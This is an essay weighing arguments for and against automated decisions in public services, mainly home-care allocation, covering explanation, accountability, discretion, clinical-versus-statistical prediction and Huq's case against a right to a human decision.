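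The person who understood Arthur isn't the one who refuses him. A minority of philosophers of law emphasise moral perception, the ability to see what matters in a situation, and on this view it may be impossible to divide the work so neatly between a visitor and a program. But if perception improves judgment, it should eventually lead to better decisions, and the argument would then be about accuracy again. Respect alone gives Arthur a stronger claim to an hour of somebody's attention than to having that person make the final decision.

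### Acting for the right reasons

An official who refuses Arthur because she dislikes his accent wrongs him, even though refusal is the correct result. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and B. J. Strawser used similar reasoning to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply that disputes their argument, reports their view that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, because a weapon can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

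Purves and his co-authors compare the weapon with human soldiers whose motives are flawed. A racist soldier might kill only legitimate targets, as a decent soldier would, but an army would still have good reason not to send him. A sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons is also troubling, and a machine is more like him than like the racist. On the accounts of motivation they draw on, acting for a reason involves having an attitude towards some fact, such as taking it to count in favour of the action. They argue that a machine has no such attitudes. They think this objection always counts against using the weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do.

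The argument extends beyond war. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, expect people to hand over many morally significant decisions to machines, including those about "how benefits and burdens are distributed". Refusing someone home care is such a decision, although less is at stake than in a decision to shoot. An official can refuse Arthur for the right reason, which is that other people need the hours more, but the program refuses him because 6 is less than 15.

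*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers are at best likely to act for the right reasons, while a weapon can't act for the wrong ones. It concludes that the weapon is morally preferable, and that preferring soldiers on the basis of reasons alone would make sense only if the soldiers were ideal. Officials aren't ideal either. If one in twenty refuses people out of irritation or a wish to get home, Arthur runs a small risk of a real insult if an official decides, and no such risk if the program does. Purves and his co-authors could answer that having no bad reasons is different from having good ones, and that most officials have good ones most of the time. But their case would then depend on how often officials act for good reasons, and an argument of principle was meant to avoid that sort of comparison.

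The committee that set the threshold at 15 also had a reason, which it can explain to Arthur. It wanted the hours to go to people who can't manage without them. Legislators act in the same way when they tax people they will never meet. No member of the committee had a reason that was about Arthur in particular, but that objection applies equally to an authority whose officials add up the points by hand.

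The designers of a statistical model can offer fewer reasons. Suppose the model refuses Arthur help on the basis of his age, postcode and prescriptions. It does so because people with that combination rarely entered nursing homes, and nobody decided that they should go without help. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) makes a similar objection to AI judges, arguing that their output rests on correlations and lacks the rationale that a valid judgment needs. The model's developers can say why they chose to predict nursing-home admissions and where they put the cut-off. But if asked why Arthur's postcode should count against him, they may be able to say only that it improved the predictions. The argument from reasons is therefore stronger against learned models than against written rules, even if both refuse the same people.

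### A right to an explanation

Arthur may care more about what the authority can tell him than about what motivated its decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to explanations from hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid. On the account of rights she takes from T. M. Scanlon, a right restricts what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

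She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to argue for their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their lives around those rules, and get the institution's mistakes corrected. They can't do any of this well without knowing the rules. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, never learns what he is accused of, so he can't show that he is innocent or work out how he might have avoided arrest.

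Evidence that something has gone wrong is often not enough. Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the American agency that enforces employment laws. Other applicants with the same score but no lawyer in the family would probably not have complained, because they wouldn't have known what the test was for or whether its use was objectionable. Vredenburgh concludes that an institution should give people the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. People also need to know what generally leads to the result they want, so that they can plan ahead.

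An explanation simple enough for Arthur to use may leave out what mattered, while an accurate one made specially for him could be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help. A complex model could still make the decisions while a simpler one, tested to see whether its results match, is used to explain them. High-level descriptions can be surprisingly useful. She cites an Australian program for finding welfare overpayments that treated a year's income as if people had earned it evenly, a flaw that anyone could see from a description of the method.

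Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, is more pessimistic, arguing that it is difficult, if not impossible, for automated systems to provide what people have reason to want from explanations, and that it would be better to evaluate the systems by their outcomes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add that the duty to give reasons works largely through its effect on the person who has to give them. An official takes more care if she knows that she will have to write her reasons down. An explanation generated after a program has finished can't have this effect. They find that machine explanations serve one legal purpose very well, strengthening the decision-maker's authority. This is worrying because the same techniques could produce a reassuring account of a bad decision.

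These are serious objections to a model whose explanation only approximates what it does. They are much weaker against a points table, which the authority can send to Arthur in full. Decisions are hardest to explain when nobody can state the criteria in advance and the decider has to discover what matters along the way. In such cases, requiring an explanation that is both reliable and open to checking may make the decision somewhat less accurate, whether an official or a computer is deciding.

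Even if Vredenburgh's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a human should decide. She applies it to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms, and she thinks explanations are less burdensome for institutions to provide when an algorithm makes the decision. Suppose the official's letter to Arthur reads only "not eligible", while the program's letter lists the tasks he can do and explains that the authority keeps its hours for people who can't do them. The authority has then violated his right when the official decides, but respected it when the program does.

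The right to an explanation can be hard to combine with role-reversibility. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the jury as their model of good judgment, but jurors don't have to explain their verdicts. As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note, the law relies on deliberation to restrain them instead. Someone who wants a human decision may therefore have to choose between a person who could be in her position and a person who will give her reasons.

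### Someone to answer for the decision

If Arthur is refused, he may want to know who is responsible for the decision, whoever made it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, trace the modern debate about this to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In 2004, Matthias argued that a person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave. Machines that keep learning undermine both conditions, for their makers as well as their users. There may therefore be harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

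Arthur's refusal doesn't fall into such a gap if the program uses a points table. A committee chose the points, programmers coded them and a director signed the contract, so someone is responsible for any mistake, even if it takes an inquiry to find out who. If the refusal was correct, there is nothing to blame anyone for. But responsibility also includes answerability, which means being able to give one's reasons when asked. Arthur can reasonably ask for the reasons even if they turn out to be good, and in the version where an official decides, he knows whom to ring.

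Philosophers have proposed several ways to close the gap where it does exist. Some of those whom Lima and colleagues review regard any program, however complex, as a tool, and hold the people who design and use it responsible for what it does. Others suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do for accidents. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. The director of Irene and Arthur's authority could likewise promise to answer for every refusal her program makes, but her promise would be a formality unless she could change or withdraw the program.

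Blaming the program would help less. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot would need to respond properly to human blame to be useful in war. People already blame software. In research that Lima and colleagues cite, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Opponents of punishing machines object that a machine cannot suffer or carry guilt. A greater danger for Arthur is that anger at the program will distract people from those who chose it.

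Some institutions would like to obscure their responsibility for a decision. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call it agency laundering when an institution does this by handing the action to a technology. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, because somebody is responsible and conceals it. The authority would be laundering its agency if it raised its threshold from twelve points to fifteen to save money, then told applicants that "the system" had assessed them. Lima and colleagues warn that explanations can make agency laundering easier, because an applicant who learns which answers counted against him may seem to have controlled the result, and so to have only himself to blame, when he had no real control.

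Officials also launder their agency by blaming rules for their own decisions, and "I don't make the rules" is a much older excuse than "the computer says so". This weakens the argument as a case against computers in particular. Its defenders can still say that software makes the excuse easier to use, because when an official blames a rule in person, Arthur can ask her which rule she means and who made it.

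Involving a person in the decision again won't help if she has no control over it. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame and so protect the system, even though she had little power over what it did. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. Suppose an official signs forty of the program's refusals an hour. If one of them leaves a man lying on his kitchen floor, her signature will be on his letter. Anyone who wants a human decision for the sake of responsibility should therefore reject this arrangement as firmly as one with no official at all, because the person who answers for a refusal has to be someone who could have prevented it.

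John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having. If an official has enough care hours for only one of two people with equally strong claims, she will fail somebody whatever she does, and she may feel guilty for years. A machine could make such tragic choices for her. Lauritz Munch and his co-authors argue more broadly that being responsible for a wrong is bad for the person who committed it, so there is some reason to prefer automated decisions where the risk of wrongdoing is high.

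Both arguments deserve some weight, because many officials find this work distressing. But that distress can be useful, because an official who has had to refuse four people she wanted to help will probably complain to her manager, and if enough officials complain, councillors may learn that the budget is too small. Having a program refuse the same four people wouldn't produce those complaints. An authority can also relieve its officials without creating a responsibility gap, by having a committee set the priorities in public and answer for them. Danaher's argument is most persuasive when two claims are equal and further thought wouldn't separate them. Arthur's claim is weaker than those of the people who will get the hours, so the official who refuses him has no guilt that a machine would need to spare her. She can tell him why she refused and still be sorry that his house is quiet.

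## Individual cases and the need for judgment

The program refused Arthur Bell correctly because his form had a field for every relevant fact. Few forms do, and some people want a human to decide because an applicant will eventually have a relevant fact that the form's designer didn't foresee. Unlike the arguments from respect, this argument can be supported or weakened by evidence about how well officials and programs perform, because it is mainly about getting decisions right.

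### Why frontline work leaves room for discretion

The classic account of discretion is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. A legislature may set the rate of a benefit, but a clerk decides whether an applicant's evidence is sufficient. Thousands of such decisions add up to the policy that people experience.

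Lipsky gave three reasons why managers don't abolish discretion, even though it causes them a good deal of trouble. The first is that frontline situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. No manual could tell a police officer how to intervene in every quarrel, and Lipsky thought that officers who had to carry one would probably refuse to go out on the street. The second is that the public wants officials to notice people's circumstances and show some compassion. Uniform sentencing might make the courts less unequal, but people want the law to take account of how a particular offence came about. The third is that discretion protects workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. This last reason is better at explaining why discretion survives than at justifying it, because it would hold even if discretion did clients no good.

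Lipsky also noticed that adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply only the basic ones consistently and had to choose among the rest. A computer can apply ten thousand rules to every applicant. Software has therefore weakened one source of the discretion he found, and the case for keeping officials now depends on situations that no rule foresees and on the wish for compassion.

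### How software moved discretion to the designer

When Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines, the Dutch office that awarded student grants had already gone a long way towards doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change. Officials there once knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parents kept a small shop and poor accounts, the official estimated their income. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

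Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff maintain the system and no longer handle cases. They argue that discretion moved to the system's designers, who chose, for example, one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Because the system handled everyone's files, the designers' mistake could affect more people than one official's mistake would have.

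The designer of an automated system never meets the applicants, so she can't respond to their individual circumstances. Until 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the prosecutor to reduce a speeding fine. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. Bovens and Zouridis regard such "digital rigidity" as a new form of arbitrariness, different from the partiality of officials, because a program can be arbitrary by ignoring circumstances that ought to count.

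The same change did students some good, because it kept officials' personal impressions out of the decision. Officials had sometimes given a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

### What individual justice leaves to a person

Individual justice is the idea that decisions about people should be based on their own circumstances, not on generalisations about people like them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Reuben Binns, 2019) traces the idea to Aristotle, who said that like cases should be treated alike but also that there are matters on which nobody can "pronounce rightly in general terms". German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

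A strict reading of individual justice rules out statistical prediction. Geddes comes close to this position in *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), arguing that predictive algorithms in the courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice because their authority comes from facts about populations. Binns agrees that an algorithm can't meet the ideal, because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same outcome, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. He points out that a model can satisfy computer scientists' standard of individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results, and still generalise, though about smaller groups.

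Yet he describes a fairly modest role for a person. He writes of a need for "occasional individualised consideration", in which someone looks at information that the algorithm doesn't consider and reasons about mitigating circumstances in ways that it could not. The missing traffic sign is an example of the first task, because the Dutch computer never received that fact. A driver who was speeding because his wife was in labour beside him would require the second. Even if the computer had a field for labour, somebody would first have to decide whether it excuses speeding, and by how much.

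### Two applicants with the same answers

To put the part of the argument about missing information formally, let *x* stand for everything the authority has recorded about an applicant and *f* for the program, so that *f*(*x*) is the number of hours it awards. Two applicants with the same *x* get the same number of hours, however much they differ in ways that *x* leaves out.

Edith Moss and Nora Finch are both 84 and live alone in the same street. Both have some difficulty washing and dressing, and both score thirteen points, so the program awards each seven hours of care a week. Nora's neighbour comes in every morning to help her wash. Edith's neighbour, who died in May, used to do the same. That help took about forty minutes a day, or nearly five hours a week, so Edith now needs about twelve hours. The form has a field for difficulty with washing but none for who helps, and the two women's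 answers are identical.

Suppose that a hundred applicants have given these same answers, and that ninety need seven hours a week while ten, like Edith, need twelve. The program can award everybody seven and leave ten people five hours short, or award everybody twelve and spend 450 hours a week on people who don't need them. If it were designed to minimise the average squared error, it would award 7.5 hours, which is wrong for all hundred. A more sophisticated program with the same inputs would do no better, because Edith and Nora have the same *x*. Adding a random element could give them different awards, but the difference would have nothing to do with the neighbour.

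This argument follows from logic alone and applies to any program with a fixed set of inputs, but it doesn't show that a person would notice the difference. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for evidence that doctors do. They studied patients who had come to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut, where a doctor had to decide whether to admit each one. A standard risk score for this decision uses nine recorded facts. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine, then checked whether the doctors' decisions within a group were still correlated with which patients later came to harm. They found evidence that the doctors were using something outside the nine facts, but it was only suggestive because most groups contained just a handful of patients.

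Comparing patients with the same total score gave stronger evidence, because the doctors' decisions still predicted harm at most levels of the score. A related paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), turns this idea into a general test. The test groups cases that no program in a given class can usefully tell apart. If a person's predictions still track the outcomes closely enough within those groups, no program in that class can fully account for what the person adds.

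But Alur and colleagues also found that risk scores were highly competitive with the doctors overall. Someone can know something the program doesn't and still judge no better overall, because she may weigh the recorded facts badly. The identical-inputs argument is therefore a stronger reason to include what she knows in the decision than to let her make it.

### Objections to relying on an official

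The obvious remedy is to add a field to the form that records who helps with washing. Edith and Nora would then no longer have the same *x*, and the program could award Edith twelve hours. This is often the best thing to do, because it helps every applicant who has lost a helper, including those who would never have mentioned the loss.

It doesn't work indefinitely, though. Next month's applicant may have a neighbour who still comes every morning but has started to drop her, or one who helps with washing but steals from her pension. Twenty yes-or-no fields allow more than a million combinations of answers, and a model that learns from past cases will have few or no examples of most of them. In the hospital data, nine inputs were enough to leave most groups nearly empty. Written rules are limited in a different way, because a committee has to decide how much weight to give a fact before anyone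 has reported it.

A program that reads free text or holds a conversation is a more serious challenge. Edith could write that her neighbour has died, and *x* would then include whatever she said. The formal point would still be true, but it would matter much less, since two applicants would rarely write the same thing. Officials work under the same constraint, because an official who never learns about the neighbour can't tell Edith from Nora either. But an official, unlike a form, can ask questions that nobody fixed in advance, so if Edith hesitates over the word "washing", the official can ask why. Once a program can do that too, anyone who wants a human to decide has to show that the program gives the answer the wrong weight.

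Critics also object that officials don't judge individuals either. They use stereotypes and rules of thumb, and the Dutch official who paid girls less was applying a cruder rule than any designer would put in writing. Lipsky likewise wrote that heavy caseloads force workers to process people in batches. At best they do this more or less fairly, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes.

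That is true, and it means that an official's presence doesn't make a decision individual. But the problem of Edith remains, because the program still has no information about her neighbour. People can also correct an official's rule of thumb more easily during a conversation than after it, if the official is listening. The student who came by car could have explained that he had borrowed it, though nothing in Bovens and Zouridis's account suggests that the head of department asked him. Like the argument from recognition, this argument works only if officials have enough time to ask.

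The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that discretion favours people who plead their case well, which a form with no room for pleading would not do.

Suppose Nora's son is a solicitor who writes a moving letter about her mornings, while Edith tells the official that she mustn't grumble. Nora may get the twelve hours. Lipsky describes clients who work out how to win officials' favour, and others who keep quiet for fear of annoying them. He thought the dilemma was worst for poor people and for those who differ from the staff in race or language.

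An authority can reduce this unfairness by having officials ask everybody the same open question, so that Edith doesn't have to volunteer anything. It can also require officials to justify each exception with a fact about need, which the solicitor's letter may not contain. Managers can then compare the exceptions that different officials grant. Articulate people will probably still do somewhat better. They also do better with fixed forms, because they can work out which answers earn points, but charm alone doesn't earn points on a form. Whether the remaining unfairness is worth accepting depends on how many people like Edith the authority would otherwise miss.

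### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, gave the best-known example of a fact that should override a prediction. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the prediction, even if the formula had been right about him for years.

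The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the matter by itself. It is also rare, so the formula's author had no reason to include it. Few of the facts that seem important to an official during a visit are like this. Meehl warned that clinicians too often treat a case as exceptional when the formula would have been right about it.

Some invented figures show how much harm officials can do by overruling a program on a hunch. Suppose a program chooses between seven and twelve hours and gets 90 applicants in 100 right. An official spots three of the ten mistakes, each for a solid reason such as a neighbour's death, and corrects them, which makes 93 right. She then changes ten more awards on hunches. If her hunches are no better than chance, the program was right about roughly nine of those ten, so she makes nine awards wrong and corrects one. The total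 falls to 85, five fewer than if she had changed nothing.

If there are two possible awards and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should change the program's answer only when it is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. The odds start at nine to one that the program is right, so the new fact must be more than nine times as common among people it gets wrong as among people it gets right. If leaving someone short of care is three times as bad as giving unneeded hours, the fact need only be more than three times as common to justify raising an award. The loss of a neighbour who helped with washing could well meet either threshold. The observation that an applicant "looked frail" is probably too weak for both, because the points for dressing and washing already count most of her frailty.

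Meehl's example supports giving people the power to make exceptions, provided they use it sparingly. Many institutions assume that their staff will strike this balance. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they are based on the unexamined belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

### Hearing the exception without deciding every case

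Edith needs somebody who can learn about her neighbour and see that this changes her award. The program got Nora's hours right, so Edith's case doesn't show that an official must work those out as well. If thirty applicants in a thousand have a fact that the form leaves out, an official could decide those thirty cases and leave the other 970 to the program.

The thirty are hard to find. The program can't pick them out because its inputs for Edith and Nora are the same, so an instruction to refer unusual cases to an official would refer both women or neither. The authority has to learn about exceptions some other way, which means someone has to give every applicant a real chance to mention them, even though few will have anything to add. Whoever hears about an exception must also be able to change the award or pass the case to somebody who can.

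Bovens and Zouridis propose arrangements of this kind. A hardship clause would let an agency depart from its rules when the program doesn't cover someone's circumstances or produces a patently unjust result. A charter would guarantee an individual assessment to anyone who asks for one. They also suggest that panels of clients help refine the system, so that a recurring exception can become a field on the form. They accept that a large welfare state can no longer expect an official to account for every case. A guarantee that depends on asking would do little for Edith, who is reluctant to complain, so the open question during the visit matters more to her than the charter does.

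How far this division of labour can go depends on the law being applied. Bovens and Zouridis observe that if-then rules are easy to turn into software, whereas some laws only list the interests an official must weigh. They confine their account to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. A decision about a student grant depends mostly on facts the agency can list beforehand, so exceptions should be few. When a social worker has to judge whether a child is safe at home, hardly any of the important facts can be listed beforehand, and hearing what is exceptional about the family takes nearly as much work as making the whole decision.

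## The case for letting machines decide

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning program that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) lists the episode among signs of public unease about machines. Families whose defective pipes stayed in the ground longer gained nothing from having a person choose where to dig.

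Those who would let machines decide think that many decisions about care are like this one. They believe an applicant is entitled to the award most likely to be right, in time for it to help her. If a program is better than officials at providing that, they argue, an authority harms applicants by keeping its officials in charge.

### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl offered his broken-leg example as an exception to a rule he defended, that formulas predict better than experts. His 1954 book called it clinical prediction when a professional weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues, and statistical prediction when a formula gives each fact a fixed weight and produces the answer. Meehl reviewed twenty studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper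 on forensic science, recounts that the formulas consistently did better than skilled people and clinical psychologists responded with hostility and disbelief.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did so in only 6 to 16 per cent. The result varied little with the task or the clinicians' experience.

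In many studies, neither clinicians nor formulas had much of an advantage. Since a formula usually costs far less than a clinician, similar performance is a reason to use the formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, accordingly summarized the evidence by calling the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

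In the meta-analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the facts included material from a clinical interview. This casts some doubt on the view that meeting the applicant improves an official's judgment. Interviews can still be useful, because the studies compared ways of combining facts, and a formula can use facts that came from an interview.

Every study in the meta-analysis is more than 25 years old, so none could have tested the models an authority might buy today. Later assessments vary. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, judged that his conclusion had held up extremely well. But *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) noted that simple rules of thumb, which some psychologists propose as models of human judgment, had occasionally beaten statistical models. It also warned that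 doctors can't easily apply reviews that combine medicine with finance and education. According to *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement* (2024), it is still unclear whether data-driven tools do better than clinical judgment alone in general practice. Tools built on medical records tend to work better for populations than for individuals, partly because the records rarely show how severe a disease is.

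Figures from the courts are more striking. Huq cites work by Richard Berk and colleagues on people charged with domestic violence. About 20 per cent of those whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that a program could halve that figure by choosing whom to release. But a program that predicts better than officials may still predict poorly. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* discusses *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that predictions of life outcomes, such as a person's future income, are unreliable. If a program predicted 60 of every 100 nursing-home admissions and officials predicted 50, an authority should still hesitate to withhold care on the basis of either set of predictions.

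### Different officials, different answers

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in their 2021 book *Noise* that institutions worry a lot about bias but hardly at all about inconsistency. Bias is an average error in one direction, as when officials generally award too little. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, as when a person's award depends partly on which official happens to handle it.

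The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. If the size of a mistake counts by its square, so that an award four hours out is four times as bad as one that is two hours out, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the awards. Suppose that an applicant ought to get ten hours a week, and that three officials would give her seven, ten and thirteen. Their bias is zero, because the awards average ten, but their average squared error is (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3, or 6. A program that always gave her eight hours would have no noise and a bias of two hours, so its error would be 4. By this measure, the program is better than the officials, even though none of them is mean on average and the program leaves everyone like her two hours short.

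American federal judges, for example, once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang later found that sentencing differences between judges had doubled, and that a defendant could get six months longer in prison just by being assigned a harsh judge. In another study, she found that racial disparities had also grown.

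This is a strong argument against leaving officials to decide however they like, but it has two weaknesses. First, not all variation is unwanted, as Huq concedes. Two officials may award different hours because only one of them asked whether a neighbour helps. An authority could test for noise by sending several officials the same file, but then none of them could discover anything the file left out. Second, the applicant who should get ten hours has some chance of getting them from an official but none from the program. A defender of the program can answer that its error is the same every time, whereas no single correction would fix the awards of three officials who disagree. An auditor who found the program's error could therefore correct everyone's award at once, but only if somebody is looking for it.

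### What a slow decision costs

Irene Dale's neighbour leaves next month. Suppose the authority has a queue, and an official who would award her the correct twelve hours a week can't decide for sixteen weeks. The program would award her seven hours a week today. By the time the official's award began, Irene would have had 112 hours of help under the program's award. The official's award wouldn't overtake the program's running total until the thirty-ninth week, and without help she might have fallen on the stairs long before then.

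Officials' time also costs money that could pay for care. If each decision takes an official four hours, a thousand decisions take four thousand hours. Even if an official's hour cost no more than a care worker's, the same money would pay for seven hours of care a week for eleven people for a year. Huq cites the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that every procedural safeguard uses limited resources, so at some point another safeguard costs more than it is worth to the people it protects.

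The saving is easy to exaggerate. If an official still has to visit Irene to collect the facts, most of the four hours remain. A quick decision also does little for her if care workers are scarce, because she will only start waiting for one sooner. And the authority may spend the money it saves on something else. Still, anyone who asks for a human decision should say how long a wait for it is reasonable, and few people who argue from respect or judgment mention this.

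### Is there a general right to a human decision?

Speed, cost and consistency would matter less if people had a right to a human decision, because a right can hold even when it is expensive to honour. Huq looked for a justification for such a right and didn't find one. He considered only governments' use of machine learning to allocate benefits or burdens to individuals, in high-volume decisions with good records of past cases. People choose the data for every such program and the outcome it predicts, so a right to "some" human involvement would always be satisfied. The right must therefore be to have a person step in after the program has classified somebody. Huq asked why the timing should matter so much, and examined four answers.

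#### Accuracy

Huq argues that the law entitles people to a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level across all cases, not to a correct decision in each one. On tasks that both people and programs can perform, the programs often make fewer errors. He is more troubled by errors that fall mainly on one race or sex. But the common measures of a fair error rate can't all be satisfied at once, and returning decisions to officials would add mistakes without solving that problem.

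#### Taking part and giving reasons

People might value taking part in a decision even if it doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that the law gives this much weight, since a defendant who represents himself must follow strict procedures that he probably doesn't understand. He also denies that a human decision is always more dignified. A program spares a claimant from an official who may rank her in minutes after hearing her failings aired, or may simply dislike her. He suspects that the demand for a person is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that what now seems cold may seem ordinary to the next generation. The point about dignity is persuasive for anyone who is ashamed to be claiming, but it is a reason to offer people a choice, because Irene may prefer the official while a neighbour prefers the form.

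Catherine Taylor's case is harder for him. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The program had flagged her by mistake, and the error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show that anyone refused by a program should be able to give their reasons to a human being.

Huq replies that one cannot judge a right of appeal by the most deserving person who would use it. Suppose a program refuses care to 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them. Thirty of those 50 appeal, and so do 190 of the 950 who were correctly refused. If the reviewer gets four in five appeals right, she corrects 24 wrong refusals but also grants care to 38 people who don't qualify, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 64. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, so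 the 20 people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal may well be the worst off.

On these invented numbers, however, the appeals do more good than harm if leaving someone without care she needs is at least twice as bad as giving care to someone who could manage. Huq would answer that a benefit given to the wrong person could have gone to somebody in need. With a fixed budget he is right, since each of the 38 mistaken awards may leave another applicant without enough care. His argument is much weaker for a benefit that the state has to pay to everyone who qualifies.

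Huq has two further replies. First, many rules fix the relevant facts in advance, so a claimant's extra reasons couldn't change the result. Second, if the program lacks a fact that matters, the agency should add it for everyone, because correcting one person's award at a time may delay the proper repair. Huq argues that Taylor should ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, not just whether it was wrong about her. He observes that criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people. The comparison doesn't help him much, because those courts hear appeals and don't dismiss a prisoner's new evidence on the grounds that the trial system performs well overall.

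#### Being judged as an individual

Huq next considers whether the state owes people decisions based on reasons that are about them. He thinks the state routinely acts without giving reasons, for instance when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. A program's decisions do have reasons behind them, but its designers supplied those reasons earlier. Officials also generalise instead of treating people as individuals, and a program can use evidence about an individual if it has any.

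He does find some merit in the objection when the state claims that a person *did* something. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend who walks past believes it because she can see it. They may both be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. A program that accuses a woman of hiding income because people like her often do relies on the same kind of evidence as the owner. Penalties based on such evidence don't deter anyone, because being honest doesn't protect people from them.

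Huq sets this aside, arguing that deterrence is the state's concern and not the woman's. That seems too quick. If honesty couldn't have protected her, she had no way to avoid the penalty, and she can surely complain of that. But her complaint is about the evidence, since it would apply equally to an official who relied on the same statistics and would no longer hold if the program had checked her payslips.

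#### Effects on everyone else

A human decision might also benefit people other than the applicant. Officials slow the state down, which may be good when it is about to use force. They can keep the law open to change, and a right to involve them might stop institutions from trusting software too much or gaining too much power over the public. Huq takes the worry about power seriously, but thinks it is unrealistic to expect scattered individuals to correct the problem by asking for human decisions one at a time. Audits, or laws that break up concentrations of power, would address it more directly. All of these are reasons to design an institution in a certain way, but they don't give Irene a claim of her own.

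### A better decision instead

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not depend on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and it should respect due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), arguing that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

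Coglianese predicts that public calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way, at least in some fields, to calls for a right to a machine decision. eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and those who use it are apparently more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. Some government tribunals, by contrast, leave people waiting years for a human decision.

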